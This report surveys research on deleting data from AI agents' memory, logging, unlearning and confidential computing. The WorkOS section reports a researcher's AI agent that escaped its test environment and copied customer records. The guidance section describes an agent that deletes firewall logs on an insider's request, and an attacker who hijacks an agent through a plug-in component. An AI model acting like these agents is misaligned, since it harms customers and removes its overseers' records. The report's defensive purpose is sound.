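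*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling it or giving it up. It also warns that a summary can lose exact identifiers and dates. Without them, an operator will find it harder to trace the summary to its source.

Some systems keep old memories on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, distinguishes deletion from forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to appear but leaves some form of it in storage. One system in the survey keeps every version of a memory for auditors and excludes outdated versions from normal searches. Those versions stay out of the results only if the search software filters by the label that marks them as outdated.

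### Memories marked as invalid

Shen and colleagues tested whether memory systems follow such labels. They did not ask the systems to erase anything, so their results show whether a system enforces an "invalid" mark but not whether it can delete data.

Researchers gave each of five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let personal information go to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. The researchers then asked an ordinary question on the subject, passed the closest matches to a language model, and had the model choose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old policy allowed. Each system had 810 trials, ten for each combination of nine scenarios and nine models.

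The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. Sometimes they wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one if the system allowed it. Otherwise they supplied plain text saying that one policy had replaced the other, and left the system to determine what to mark. The systems failed in three ways.

| Failure | Where it happened | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| The revocation was never recorded | cognee, langmem and mem0, given plain text | Stored both policies and marked neither, in all nine scenarios |
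| The application could not see the mark | Zep | Marked the old policy in six of nine scenarios but returned it without the mark |
| The mark was visible but had no effect | Graphiti, and mem0 with its filter off | Returned the old policy every time, ranked above the new one |

mem0's default settings do hide expired records, and the researchers turned that filter off to measure its effect. With the filter on, mem0 failed only when it had to recognize the revocation in plain text.

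On Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0, the models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). In the scenario about personal information, they allowed the export in 170 of 180. The models received the text of both policies without marks or dates, so nothing showed which was current. More capable models were no safer as a group. The highest and lowest rates, 60% and 15%, both came from cheaper models. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the overall rate only to 37.2%.

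Removing marked records before the model saw them reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero. Shen and colleagues also built a guard between the agent and its memory that withholds marked records, then looks for pairs of contradictory facts and withholds the older one. The guard also reduced unsafe actions to zero on the two systems with visible marks, but there it used the same marks as the simple filter. Zep shows no marks, so the guard had to rely on contradictions. It caught only four of 14 revoked facts, and models took 315 unsafe actions in 810 trials, compared with 364 without the guard.

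Even a filter that catches every memory marked as withdrawn can fail once an agent has acted on the old policy and saved its decision, because the decision is a new record without that mark. In tests on Graphiti, the researchers saved such decisions and gave related tasks to new agents. With the filter on, the next agent still took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, rising to 83.1% two tasks later. When Graphiti's own software chose what to save, it kept only 22 of 358 decisions as current records, and the next agent took the unsafe action in 7.5% of runs. An operator who marks a memory as withdrawn therefore also has to find the conclusions the agent drew from it.

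### Recovering a secret after its source is gone

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested actual deletion. The researchers created fictional users, each with a secret code. The agent read a message containing the code, the memory software built a summary, and the researchers then deleted the message. In an otherwise identical control, the agent read a neutral message instead. Finally, the researchers asked the agent for the code.

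With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, one question recovered the exact code for 136 of 200 users. In a second set with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording, it recovered 128 of 200. The controls recovered none in either set. If *Rec* is the share of codes recovered, the effect of having seen the message is

$$\Delta Rec = Rec_{deleted} - Rec_{never\ seen} = 0.68 - 0 = 0.68$$

for the first set. Without the controls, a critic could argue that the model had guessed some codes or worked them out from a pattern in the other memories. Because the controls recovered none, the exposure explains all of the recovery.

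A deletion test can wrongly credit a system with deleting something it never stored. To prevent this, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, pair each conversation with a copy that leaves out the request to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the copy. The researchers tested six memory systems with 135 requests, and none fully satisfied more than 1.5% of them. The systems either left the information open to simple attacks or deleted far more than the user had asked.

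Saleh and colleagues built their summaries by joining the original messages word for word, so it isn't surprising that the codes survived. In a more informative experiment, they stored the three parts of each code (a region, a word and a number) in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. An operator who searched the memory for the complete code would have found nothing, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, the models never recovered a whole code, but they usually revealed the other two parts.

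The researchers also nearly missed some of the leaks because their prompt asked for the answer in one format and the scoring program expected another. In one test, two models scored zero although their replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. A company testing its own deletion process should therefore search the full replies as well as the scored answers.

A filter that stopped the agent from re-saving a recovered code had no effect on the copies already in memory. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers either removed every summary that had drawn on the deleted message or rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. They had a complete record of which messages went into each summary, which a real system may lack.

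### How far wider deletion gets

In Saleh and colleagues' main test, the secret survived because a summary repeated it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies secrets that a reader can work out from messages that never state them. Its 15 long fictional conversations contain 456 such facts, each stated in at least one message and implied by about eight others together.

In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. Even without a message that states this directly, a reader could infer it from messages showing that the company hired the firm, that a certain woman owns it, that she is married to a certain man, and that he is the chief financial officer. If two messages support each of these four links, 2⁴ = 16 combinations of messages reveal the secret, and deleting both messages for any one link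 eliminates them all.

In general, let *D* be the messages that state the fact and 𝒮 the collection of smallest sets of messages that imply it. Deleting a set of messages *X* removes the fact if

$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } S \in \mathcal{S}$$

The deletion must include every direct statement of the fact and at least one message from every set that implies it. Besides the direct statement, this took an average of only three messages and never more than five.

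Zhang and colleagues tested five memory designs with four models and measured recovery in two ways. In the first, they asked the assistant a multiple-choice question and let it search its memory as usual. In the second, they gave the same model every surviving memory that came from the relevant messages. The table shows the range across the 20 combinations.

| What the researchers deleted | Recovered through the assistant's own search | Recovered from everything relevant that survived |
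|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The direct statement and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages that search ranked highest | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The same, plus ten messages that a model chose from the top twenty | 4–33% | 39–76% |

After the widest deletion, the assistant answered at most a third of the questions when it had to search its memories itself, but the same model could still recover between 39% and 76% of the facts when given the right memories. An operator who tested only the assistant's own searches might think the deletion had largely worked, even though a differently worded question or a better search tool might bring those memories up.

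The ten extra deletions would have been enough for every fact if they had included the right messages. But the search found only about half of the evidence, because other messages resembled the request more closely. In a smaller test of three designs, deleting all twenty candidates still left 43% to 72% of the facts recoverable. Letting the model choose its ten deletions from sixty candidates worked better, lowering recovery by 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points.

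Wider deletion also removes unrelated material. In the three designs that summarize or rewrite conversations, on average about six of the ten extra messages had nothing to do with the secret.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the conversations so that every fact could be inferred. The results therefore don't show how often this is possible with real memories. But the models did need the evidence, since they recovered none of the facts when given only the question and the possible answers.

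### Deletion by provenance

Searching for similar text is an unreliable way to find what came from a deleted record. A better method is to note, whenever the model writes a memory, what it was reading at the time. Suppose the support agent reads a customer's message *r*, which mentions an illness while disputing a payment. The agent writes a summary *s*₁ of the day's cases. A week later it writes a profile *s*₂ of the customer from that summary, and then uses the profile in an answer *a* to a colleague:

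$$r \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow a$$

| Item | What the model read to write it | If the operator deletes only *r* | If the operator deletes by provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message *r* | Nothing, because the customer wrote it | Gone | Gone |
| Summary *s*₁ | *r* and 30 other messages | Remains | Gone, or rebuilt from the other 30 |
| Profile *s*₂ | *s*₁ | Remains | Gone, or rebuilt from the new *s*₁ |
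| Answer *a* | *s*₂ and the colleague's question | Remains | Gone |

Ohrimenko defines the set to delete by following the arrows as far as they go:

$$Dep(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' :\, m \in context(m')} Dep(m')$$

Here *context*(*m*′) is everything the model read when it wrote *m*′. For the customer's message, *Dep*(*r*) = {*r*, *s*₁, *s*₂, *a*}. The set includes the answer because information about the illness could have reached it through the summary and profile, even though the model didn't read *r* when it wrote the answer.

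This rule treats everything in the prompt as a source, whether or not the model used it. Ameur and colleagues also tried a looser rule that counted only the three items most similar to each new memory as sources. In a test with 71 planted secrets, the looser rule left the topics of 13 readable, while the strict rule left none.

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps such a graph and gives the model at most five relevant past messages for each reply, which keeps the chains short. In a test with 100 fictional people, the system answered questions about a fact correctly every time before deletion and 2.5% of the time afterward. It still answered almost every question about the facts it was meant to keep. A model given the whole conversation, including the user's request to remove the fact, still answered correctly in at least 96% of cases.

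Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with deleting every message whose wording was similar enough to the fact. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, that method had to remove so much that the model could answer only 25.8% of the questions about other facts. But DeLLM needs a record, kept from the start, of which messages influenced which. For a set of existing conversations without that record, it could only delete messages that matched the request.

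Once an operator has the graph, they can deal with the derived memories in several ways. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that deleting only the original record did not reduce the leak from the summary. Rewriting the summary from cleaned material, deleting it, or replacing it with a note that something had been removed each reduced the leak to zero. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) recommends withdrawing all the derived memories first and putting back only replacements that have passed a check. That order suits containment because the agent can't use the old memories during the repair.

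### Making derived memories unreadable

Ordinary deletion can leave text in unused database space and in backups. Ameur and colleagues address this with Linera, which encrypts each memory under a key that depends on the keys of its sources. In simplified form,

$$k_{memory} = H(k_{source\ 1}, \ldots, k_{source\ n}, u)$$

where *H* is a function that mixes its inputs into a new key and *u* is a value unique to that memory. To delete a source, the system changes its master key so that it can never calculate that source's key again. The keys of all the memories derived from the source then become impossible to calculate too. The operator doesn't have to find those memories, and encrypted copies in old backups also become unreadable.

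The researchers planted 71 secrets, such as door codes and invented names, in ten long conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the memories. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and imagined a thief who had every file and all the current keys. The thief could recover 70 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each memory had its own independent key, and none with Linera and the strict rule.

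### What else disappears

The strict rule can destroy a great deal of legitimate memory. If someone deletes a random share *p* of all messages, a memory that depends on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

If someone deletes 1% of the messages, a summary based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰), while one based on four has a 96% chance. Ameur and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. When the model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on about 180 messages on average, and deleting 1% of the messages destroyed 73% of the memories. When the model wrote from four messages at a time, the same deletion destroyed 3.8%.

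The agent's answers got worse after its memories were deleted. The version with long summaries scored 27.8 before the deletion and 13.8 after it, on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer. The score rose to 27.9 when the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving messages. The support agent's company could therefore enforce strict deletion without permanently reducing answer quality, if it kept the original messages and paid for the rewriting.

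Writing memories from a few messages at a time seems better than summarizing sessions because it limits the damage in advance, and it produced better answers in tests with a smaller model. However, it also makes the model more likely to copy secrets exactly. Qwen copied 68 of 71 secrets into its memories when it worked from four messages at a time, compared with 60 when it summarized sessions. Short notes without provenance could therefore leave more secrets behind than long summaries.

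Strict deletion also goes further than necessary when a record is wrong but not secret. Suppose the support agent concludes that a customer is owed a refund because its records show that they paid twice and returned the goods, either of which would be enough. If the company finds that the customer paid only once, the conclusion is still correct because they returned the goods. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated many such corrections in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* and found that only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact needed changing. A language model that recorded only the sources that supported each conclusion found 95% to 100% of the outdated ones, although its record covered as little as half of the full graph.

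The looser rule doesn't work when the aim is to remove access to information, because a conclusion can remain true and still reveal what the agent read. An operator who revokes the support agent's access to medical details needs the strict rule, but one who is correcting a payment date can use the looser one.

### Facts that other evidence gives away

Provenance connects a record to what the model wrote from it, but not to other records that support the same fact. If a user tells an assistant "I live in Paris" and later "I usually run next to river Seine", the provenance graph has no arrow between the two messages, because a person wrote both. Ohrimenko acknowledges that deleting the first message by provenance would leave the second.

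This explains why the results for Linera and MemCut look so different. Zhang and colleagues also removed everything derived from the direct statement, yet 85% to 99% of the facts were still recoverable. Ameur and colleagues planted random numbers and invented names, which no other message could imply. They state that if Alice repeats her door code in another message, deleting the first will not remove the code.

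The same problem can arise when the company revokes access to one data store but not another. Suppose it revokes the support agent's access to the contract store and removes everything the agent derived from it, but the agent can still read the sales database. If that database shows a list price of $100 and an invoice for $85, the agent can work out the customer's confidential 15% discount without any memory of the contract. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict the sales records too, which might stop the agent from doing its job.

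Ohrimenko suggests showing users the messages that match their deletion request, along with everything derived from those messages, and asking for confirmation before deleting them. A user might then notice that the message about the Seine also has to be deleted. This could work for a handful of personal facts, but hardly for an agent that reads 1,200 records a minute.

### When the data has entered a model's weights

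None of these methods removes data from a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Ordinary conversations don't change the weights, but a company could train a model on the support agent's past cases or the customer records it read. Even if the company later deletes the training file, the model may still reproduce some of the file's contents.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The most direct method is to retrain the model without the data, but this takes a lot of compute, so most research looks for less intensive ways to adjust the existing weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only when the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained without the data. Many tests check only whether the model still outputs the information, so a model that had merely been trained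 to refuse the question could pass.

Quantization, a common way of making models cheaper to run, has exposed this weakness. It rounds a model's weights so that each takes up fewer bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that unlearning often changes the weights so slightly that most of them round to the same values as before, which undoes the change. For a model with eight billion weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) gives a change of about 0.000001 per weight for a large unlearning update and a gap of about 0.00084 between steps in 4-bit rounding. The gap is about 840 times the size of the change, so only about one weight in 840 would round differently.

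In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model. Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought back unlearned content even in models that had passed an audit at full precision, while rounding to 8 bits did not. None of the seven methods combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding. The amount that returns varies widely between studies. *Forgetting That Sticks* cites earlier work in which up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge came back, but measured a rise of only 0.06 to 0.07 in its own tests.

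Some newer methods withstand rounding better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on news articles and books. Rounding to 4 bits raised the model's score for reproducing the deleted text by 4.69 points to 5.79 out of 100 for the news articles, and left it almost unchanged at 0.87 for the books. It raised the score for answering questions about the deleted news by 9.43 points to 28.80. Passing a rounding test is a lower standard than the one Yoon and colleagues propose. A company that expects to withdraw a customer's records later would be safer keeping them in a data store, where it can trace and delete what the agent derives from them, than training a model on them.

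## Records already copied: the WorkOS incident

A company can search its own agent's memory for copied records, but not a stranger's computer. In October 2026 an outside researcher's AI agent copied customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software to other companies. The researcher was running cybersecurity tests when the agent left its test environment, and its contact with WorkOS was unintended, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for testing a system's defences. A person sets a goal, and ARTEX's AI agents plan and carry out most of the steps, according to Zorz's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

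### From first access to public notice

The first access that WorkOS could confirm was on 25 October. On 30 October the agent retrieved records in bulk. An employee then noticed unusually heavy use of a system connected to the tool. WorkOS traced the queries back and took the tool off the internet the same day, but the bulk retrieval had already finished. WorkOS published its first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November and began notifying customers.

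Detection took five days, and the decision and the refusal together took less than one, so detection accounted for almost all of the exposure window. WorkOS had no permissions to revoke because it had never granted the agent any, so it contained the agent by closing the tool to everyone outside the company.

Sales staff used the tool to look up everything about an account in one place, so it combined data from several systems. The agent could reach:

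- names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and employers;
- customers' account histories;
- summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations;
- information about how customers used WorkOS products.

A few of the support messages also contained the email addresses of customers' own users. WorkOS found no evidence that anyone had reached its production services or the data in its main application. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) notes that WorkOS has not said how many customers the incident affected. At least 3,000 companies use WorkOS.

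### The gaps and their repairs

WorkOS named four gaps in the tool's protection. The table matches them with the repairs that Bot Mutiny lists.

| Gap | What it allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's programming interface was open to the internet | Anyone who found it could send requests | WorkOS took the tool offline on 30 October and blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools on 31 October |
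| The interface accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines | The agent could log in | WorkOS removed this way of logging in and is adding controls to keep such credentials out of live systems |
| The interface had no rate limit | The agent could copy records quickly | WorkOS is moving its remaining internal tools to a newer platform with stronger standard controls, presumably including rate limits |
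| Monitoring missed the activity | The agent had access for five days | WorkOS is adding alerts for unusual access and, since 3 November, has regularly tested its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX |

WorkOS also revoked or replaced the credentials for the services connected to the tool. If the agent had obtained any of these credentials, it could have kept reading data from those services after the tool closed, as the Drift attackers did with stolen tokens.

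Closing the tool to the internet was probably the most valuable repair, because it works even if someone leaves another weak credential in place. A rate limit mainly gives people more time to notice the copying. At 100 records an hour, an agent that went unnoticed for five days could still copy 12,000.

### Tracing the reads

WorkOS traced the reads to the sales tool using usage figures for its customer database, and got the times of the requests from its logs. After the first notice, the researcher contacted WorkOS and supplied request details, timestamps and traces that the agent had left behind. WorkOS and an independent forensics firm found that these matched the logs. The match is strong evidence, because someone who had only read the public notice would not have known exactly when each request arrived.

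WorkOS could not identify the researcher from its logs alone. On 2 November it knew only that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework. It also had no way to log what happened to the records once they were in the researcher's systems.

| Claim | Evidence | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's agent made the requests | The researcher's evidence matched WorkOS's logs | WorkOS and the forensics firm |
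| Only sales and support data was affected | WorkOS's investigation | The forensics firm |
| The agent's contact with WorkOS was unintended | The researcher's account | No published check |
| The researcher deleted all the data and shared none of it | The researcher's statement | No published check |

### What the researcher's word is worth

WorkOS reports that the researcher "confirmed" the deletion, but the forensics firm's published role was only to establish who had made the requests and what data they had reached, so the claim of deletion relies on the researcher's word. That word deserves some weight, and much more than a criminal's promise to delete stolen data, because the researcher came forward voluntarily and handed over evidence that proved their own responsibility.

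Even an honest researcher could miss a copy in a backup, a saved transcript of the test or a temporary file. WorkOS has not said which language model the agent used. If another company hosted the model, any records in its prompts also passed through that company's computers.

An inspector could search the researcher's machines and find a forgotten copy, but finding nothing would not prove that no copy existed elsewhere. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that a promise to forget is hard to believe because people can't prove they have forgotten something, and software can keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) mentions schemes that let a user verify deletion on embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. Verifying deletion on one such device is much easier than accounting for every place a researcher might have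 put a file.

A contract or court order may also discourage someone from using a copy, but *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner must first discover the misuse, then gather evidence and show harm. WorkOS could more easily limit the usefulness of a leaked copy. It warned customers that a fraudster could make a request look genuine by mentioning a real colleague or support conversation, and told them to verify unexpected requests, which is useful whether or not the researcher deleted everything.

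### Destroying the key

A company has more options before its data leaves. It can encrypt the data and later destroy the key, as Linera does inside an agent's own memory. Destroying the key also works on encrypted data that other people hold. *Accelerating Secure and Verifiable Data Deletion in Cloud Storage* (2023) credits this method to Boneh and Lipton and notes that it replaces deleting a lot of data with deleting a short key.

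The alternative, overwriting the data, requires access to every disk that holds it. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) reports that overwriting 500 gigabytes once can take 1.2 hours, and that 4% to 75% of the data may survive on solid-state drives.

For a small example, suppose the support agent's company wants an outside auditor to check a customer's 15% discount. The company encrypts the number *m* = 15 by adding a random secret key, *k* = 47, and keeping the last two digits:

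$$c = (m + k) \bmod 100 = (15 + 47) \bmod 100 = 62$$

The company sends the auditor 62. The auditor's agent passes that number to the company's decryption service, which subtracts the key and returns 15. The agent's context now contains the sentence "The discount is 15%".

The company then destroys every copy of the key. Anyone who has only the 62 can't recover the discount, because every number from 0 to 99 is possible with some key. For example, the discount could be 15 with a key of 47, or 20 with a key of 42. But the agent no longer needs the key, because the sentence in its context is unencrypted.

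Real systems often use one key for many records, and they make keys much longer so that trying every one would take far too long. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 encrypted contracts and its agent has opened 40 of them when the company destroys the key at 10:00.

| What the auditor has | After 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext of all 1,000 contracts | Unreadable |
| Backups of that ciphertext | Unreadable |
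| Text of the 40 opened contracts in the agent's context | Still readable |
| A summary of those 40 in the agent's memory | Still readable |

The company has protected 960 contracts without contacting the auditor. If its decryption service logged each request, the company also knows which 40 it has lost control of. If it had given the auditor the key instead of running the service itself, the auditor could have kept a copy, and destroying the company's copy would not have protected any of the contracts.

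The company must also make sure that it has destroyed the key. If the key has only ever been in working memory, whether it is gone depends on how the memory chips behave. *Bitcoin Covenants* explains that if a program has written the key to disk, erasing the key depends on erasing the disk. Traces left in a cache can also let someone recover the key. When a cloud provider encrypts the data for the company, the company has to trust the provider to delete the key.

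Encrypting the databases behind the WorkOS sales tool would not have prevented the loss, because the tool was built to display readable records and did so for any program that logged in.

### Releasing results instead of records

The company could also let the auditor's agent work on the contracts without releasing them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer in which hardware isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) explains that data can enter a TEE encrypted, with the key stored inside. The program decrypts the data there, where even the machine's owner can't read it, then works on the plain text and encrypts the output before it leaves.

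The company needs to know which program is running before it sends anything. A TEE offers remote attestation, which *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) defines as proof that the expected program is running unmodified, even though the verifier can't inspect the machine. The company could approve a program that reads the 1,000 contracts, returns the average discount and deletes the rest. If the program has no other way to send data out, the attestation is also evidence of deletion. WorkOS could not get this evidence from the researcher because the agent had copied the records to a system that WorkOS had never approved.

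Stephenson and colleagues apply the idea to an inventor who must reveal an invention to sell it. Agents for the inventor and the buyer negotiate inside a TEE. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes the session. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, reduce the program to a few lines that return the contract if the negotiation succeeds and nothing if it fails. They stress that the guarantee depends on both the hardware and the program.

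The hardware is not perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun list attacks in which researchers worked out protected data from the timing of a processor's cache or the pattern of its memory accesses. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret among several TEE providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. If *p* is the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty, they calculate that collusion doesn't pay for secrets worth up to

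$$\Phi = \frac{k\,(1-(1-p)^k)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

With *p* = 0.5 and a penalty of $1 million, one provider can be trusted with a secret worth $1 million, and a group in which three providers must collude can be trusted with a secret worth $21 million. The formula assumes that providers weigh the gain against the penalty. It doesn't cover a mistake in the approved program.

Results can also reveal the records behind them. If the auditor's agent may ask yes-or-no questions about one customer, such as "Is the discount above 50%?", it can find any whole-number discount from 0 to 100 in seven questions, because seven answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. The approved program must therefore limit both the questions it answers and what it returns.

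Ordinary software should verify the attestation, because language models do it unreliably. Bottazzi and Park had ten models play an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.445 when the prompt only claimed that a TEE protected the conversation, 0.468 when a tool confirmed the claim, and 0.091 when the tool reported a failed check. All ten became more careful after a failed check, but three revealed less after a successful check than after the claim alone. Neither the TEE nor the attestation was real, so the 2,000 runs measured only how models react to such messages. A company could avoid the problem by having its key service release the decryption key only after a successful check.

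Speed is no longer a major obstacle to confidential computing. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which it slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. Isolation is a harder problem because agents normally call outside tools and other agents. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes that the company verify every model, tool and agent involved. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds much weaker evidence for lasting memory and chains of delegation than for running a model on private data.

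A TEE suits the auditor, who needs only an average, but it would not have suited the WorkOS sales tool, because a salesperson has to read a customer's name and phone number to make a call. The company can limit the loss from a tool like that only by controlling who can access it and how many records they can read.

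## Keeping logs and deleting data: official guidance and the OpenAI preservation order

After an agent has read something it shouldn't have, its operator has to find out what it read, for whom and under which grant of access. WorkOS could confirm the outside researcher's account because its logs had the times of the requests. But a log detailed enough to answer every question about an agent will also contain much of the data the agent read, which the operator may be legally required to delete.

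### What a log has to record

Each log entry has to show what an agent read and for whom. It needs to identify the data store, the record and its version, and preferably the fields returned. It also needs to identify the person whose request led to the read, and the agent and any sub-agent that carried it out. Finally, it has to identify the grant that the enforcement point relied on, the grant's expiry time, and the chain of people and programs that passed the grant on.

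Companies often can't tell from their logs whether a person or an agent was responsible for an unauthorized action. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, its actions are indistinguishable from that person's in any audit log. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

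The data store or tool server should write the log entries, because it can record what it returned. An agent's own log may be incomplete, and a hijacked agent could falsify it. But the data store often has no information about which user or task a read was for, so the tool server has to send those details with each request.

The easiest log to build saves every prompt and every result in full. For the support agent, that would mean storing a second copy of 1,200 records a minute. If the company later revoked an employee's access to the contract store, the employee could still read the contracts by searching the log, and a thief could use the log too. According to NIST's post, companies often leave keys and tokens unprotected in their logs. The Drift attackers searched Cloudflare's support cases for that kind of secret.

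Saving full text also takes up a lot of space. The support agent makes 72,000 reads an hour, so log entries of 500 bytes each would take up 36 megabytes an hour. If each record contains 8,000 bytes of text, saving the results as well would bring the total to 612 megabytes an hour.

### A log entry without the text

The company can record identifiers and hashes instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. This invented entry covers one read by the support agent's sub-agent:

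```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:58:12.350Z",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "sub_agent": "contracts-2",
  "run": "run-4471",
  "user": "employee-208",
  "grant": "g-77 version 4",
  "grant_chain": ["employee-208", "support-agent", "contracts-2"],
  "grant_expires": "2026-12-01T10:15:00Z",
  "store": "contracts",
  "operation": "read",
  "record": "contract-1043 version 7",
  "fields": ["discount", "end_date"],
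  "decision": "allow",
  "query_hash": "a91f...",
  "result_hash": "5c07...",
  "previous_entry": "e3b8..."
}
```

An operator who searches for "support-agent" will find this read even though a sub-agent made it. The operator can also list every read made under grant g-77, which is useful if the employee had no right to pass that grant on.

The last field helps reveal tampering. The log calculates a hash for each entry *e*<sub>i</sub> from its contents and the hash of the entry before it:

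$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

If someone changes or removes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate all of them, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system.

An investigator who has only this entry can't tell from the query hash whether the sub-agent searched for one customer's discount or for every discount above 10%, or whether a planted instruction prompted the search. To see what the sub-agent read, the investigator has to open version 7 of the contract. If the company has deleted that version, the log shows that the sub-agent read contract 1043 but not what the contract contained or, perhaps, which customer to warn.

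The result hash can confirm that a leaked file is identical to what the data store returned, but it can't identify a summary, because changing a single character produces a different hash. The log entry also doesn't show what the model later wrote from the contract. Tracing that requires the separate provenance records used to clean an agent's memory.

### Working out what a hash stands for

Nobody can reverse a good hash, but anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match. With *N* possible values and a computer that tries *r* per second, this takes at most

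$$T = \frac{N}{r}$$

A plain hash gives little protection to discounts, phone numbers or birth dates, because an attacker can try every possible value. It also gives little protection to email addresses that the attacker already has on a list. The sub-agent's result consisted of a discount and an end date. If the discount is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the end date is within the next ten years, there are about 101 × 3,650 = 368,650 combinations, and a computer that tries a million a second would find the right one in less than half a second. A graphics card that tries a billion a second would get through all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds.

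A keyed hash such as HMAC, the function used in macaroons, prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. The company would store the key away from the log and let only investigators use it. Investigators could still check a leaked file against the log, but a thief with only the log could not test guesses. Equal values still give equal codes, so a thief might notice that the sub-agent got the same answer 40 times. Identifiers can also reveal information. An entry showing that an employee opened a file in a store called "medical-claims" is sensitive even without the file's contents.

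### What six cybersecurity agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives official backing to many of the controls that this report has described separately.

The agencies advise companies to verify an agent's identity and permissions on every request. In one of their scenarios, an agent much like the support agent sorts customer tickets and retrieves account information. The company adds an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its permissions, and an attacker takes the component over. Because the agent relies on approvals it received at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing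 and refunds. If the company checked permissions on every call, it could at least refuse requests after withdrawing a permission.

The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, the support agent's company could limit the agent to a single customer's records after five reads in a row that match no open case. At 20 reads a second, those five reads would take a quarter of a second. The agencies don't suggest thresholds, and a badly chosen one would keep interrupting legitimate work.

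Under the guidance, agents may not change their own privileges. They may delegate only with approval, or if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. The "grant_chain" and "grant_expires" fields in the sample entry would record these details, which the company could use to find a forgotten sub-agent.

Finally, the agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. In their example, an agent that installs security updates has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs. These precautions help against outsiders who try to cover their tracks too, as the Drift attackers did at Cloudflare.

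The agencies want companies to log the results of tool calls in readable form and to monitor prompts, memory and the model's internal reasoning. They acknowledge that the logs can become very large and repetitive, and recommend storing them efficiently. But they don't say when companies should delete the logs, so each company has to set its own limit.

The guidance is advice, and the agencies give no measurements of how well any of it works. They are also more cautious than many companies will be, recommending agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. This would arguably rule out the support agent.

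### NIST's project on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project in which NIST would build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

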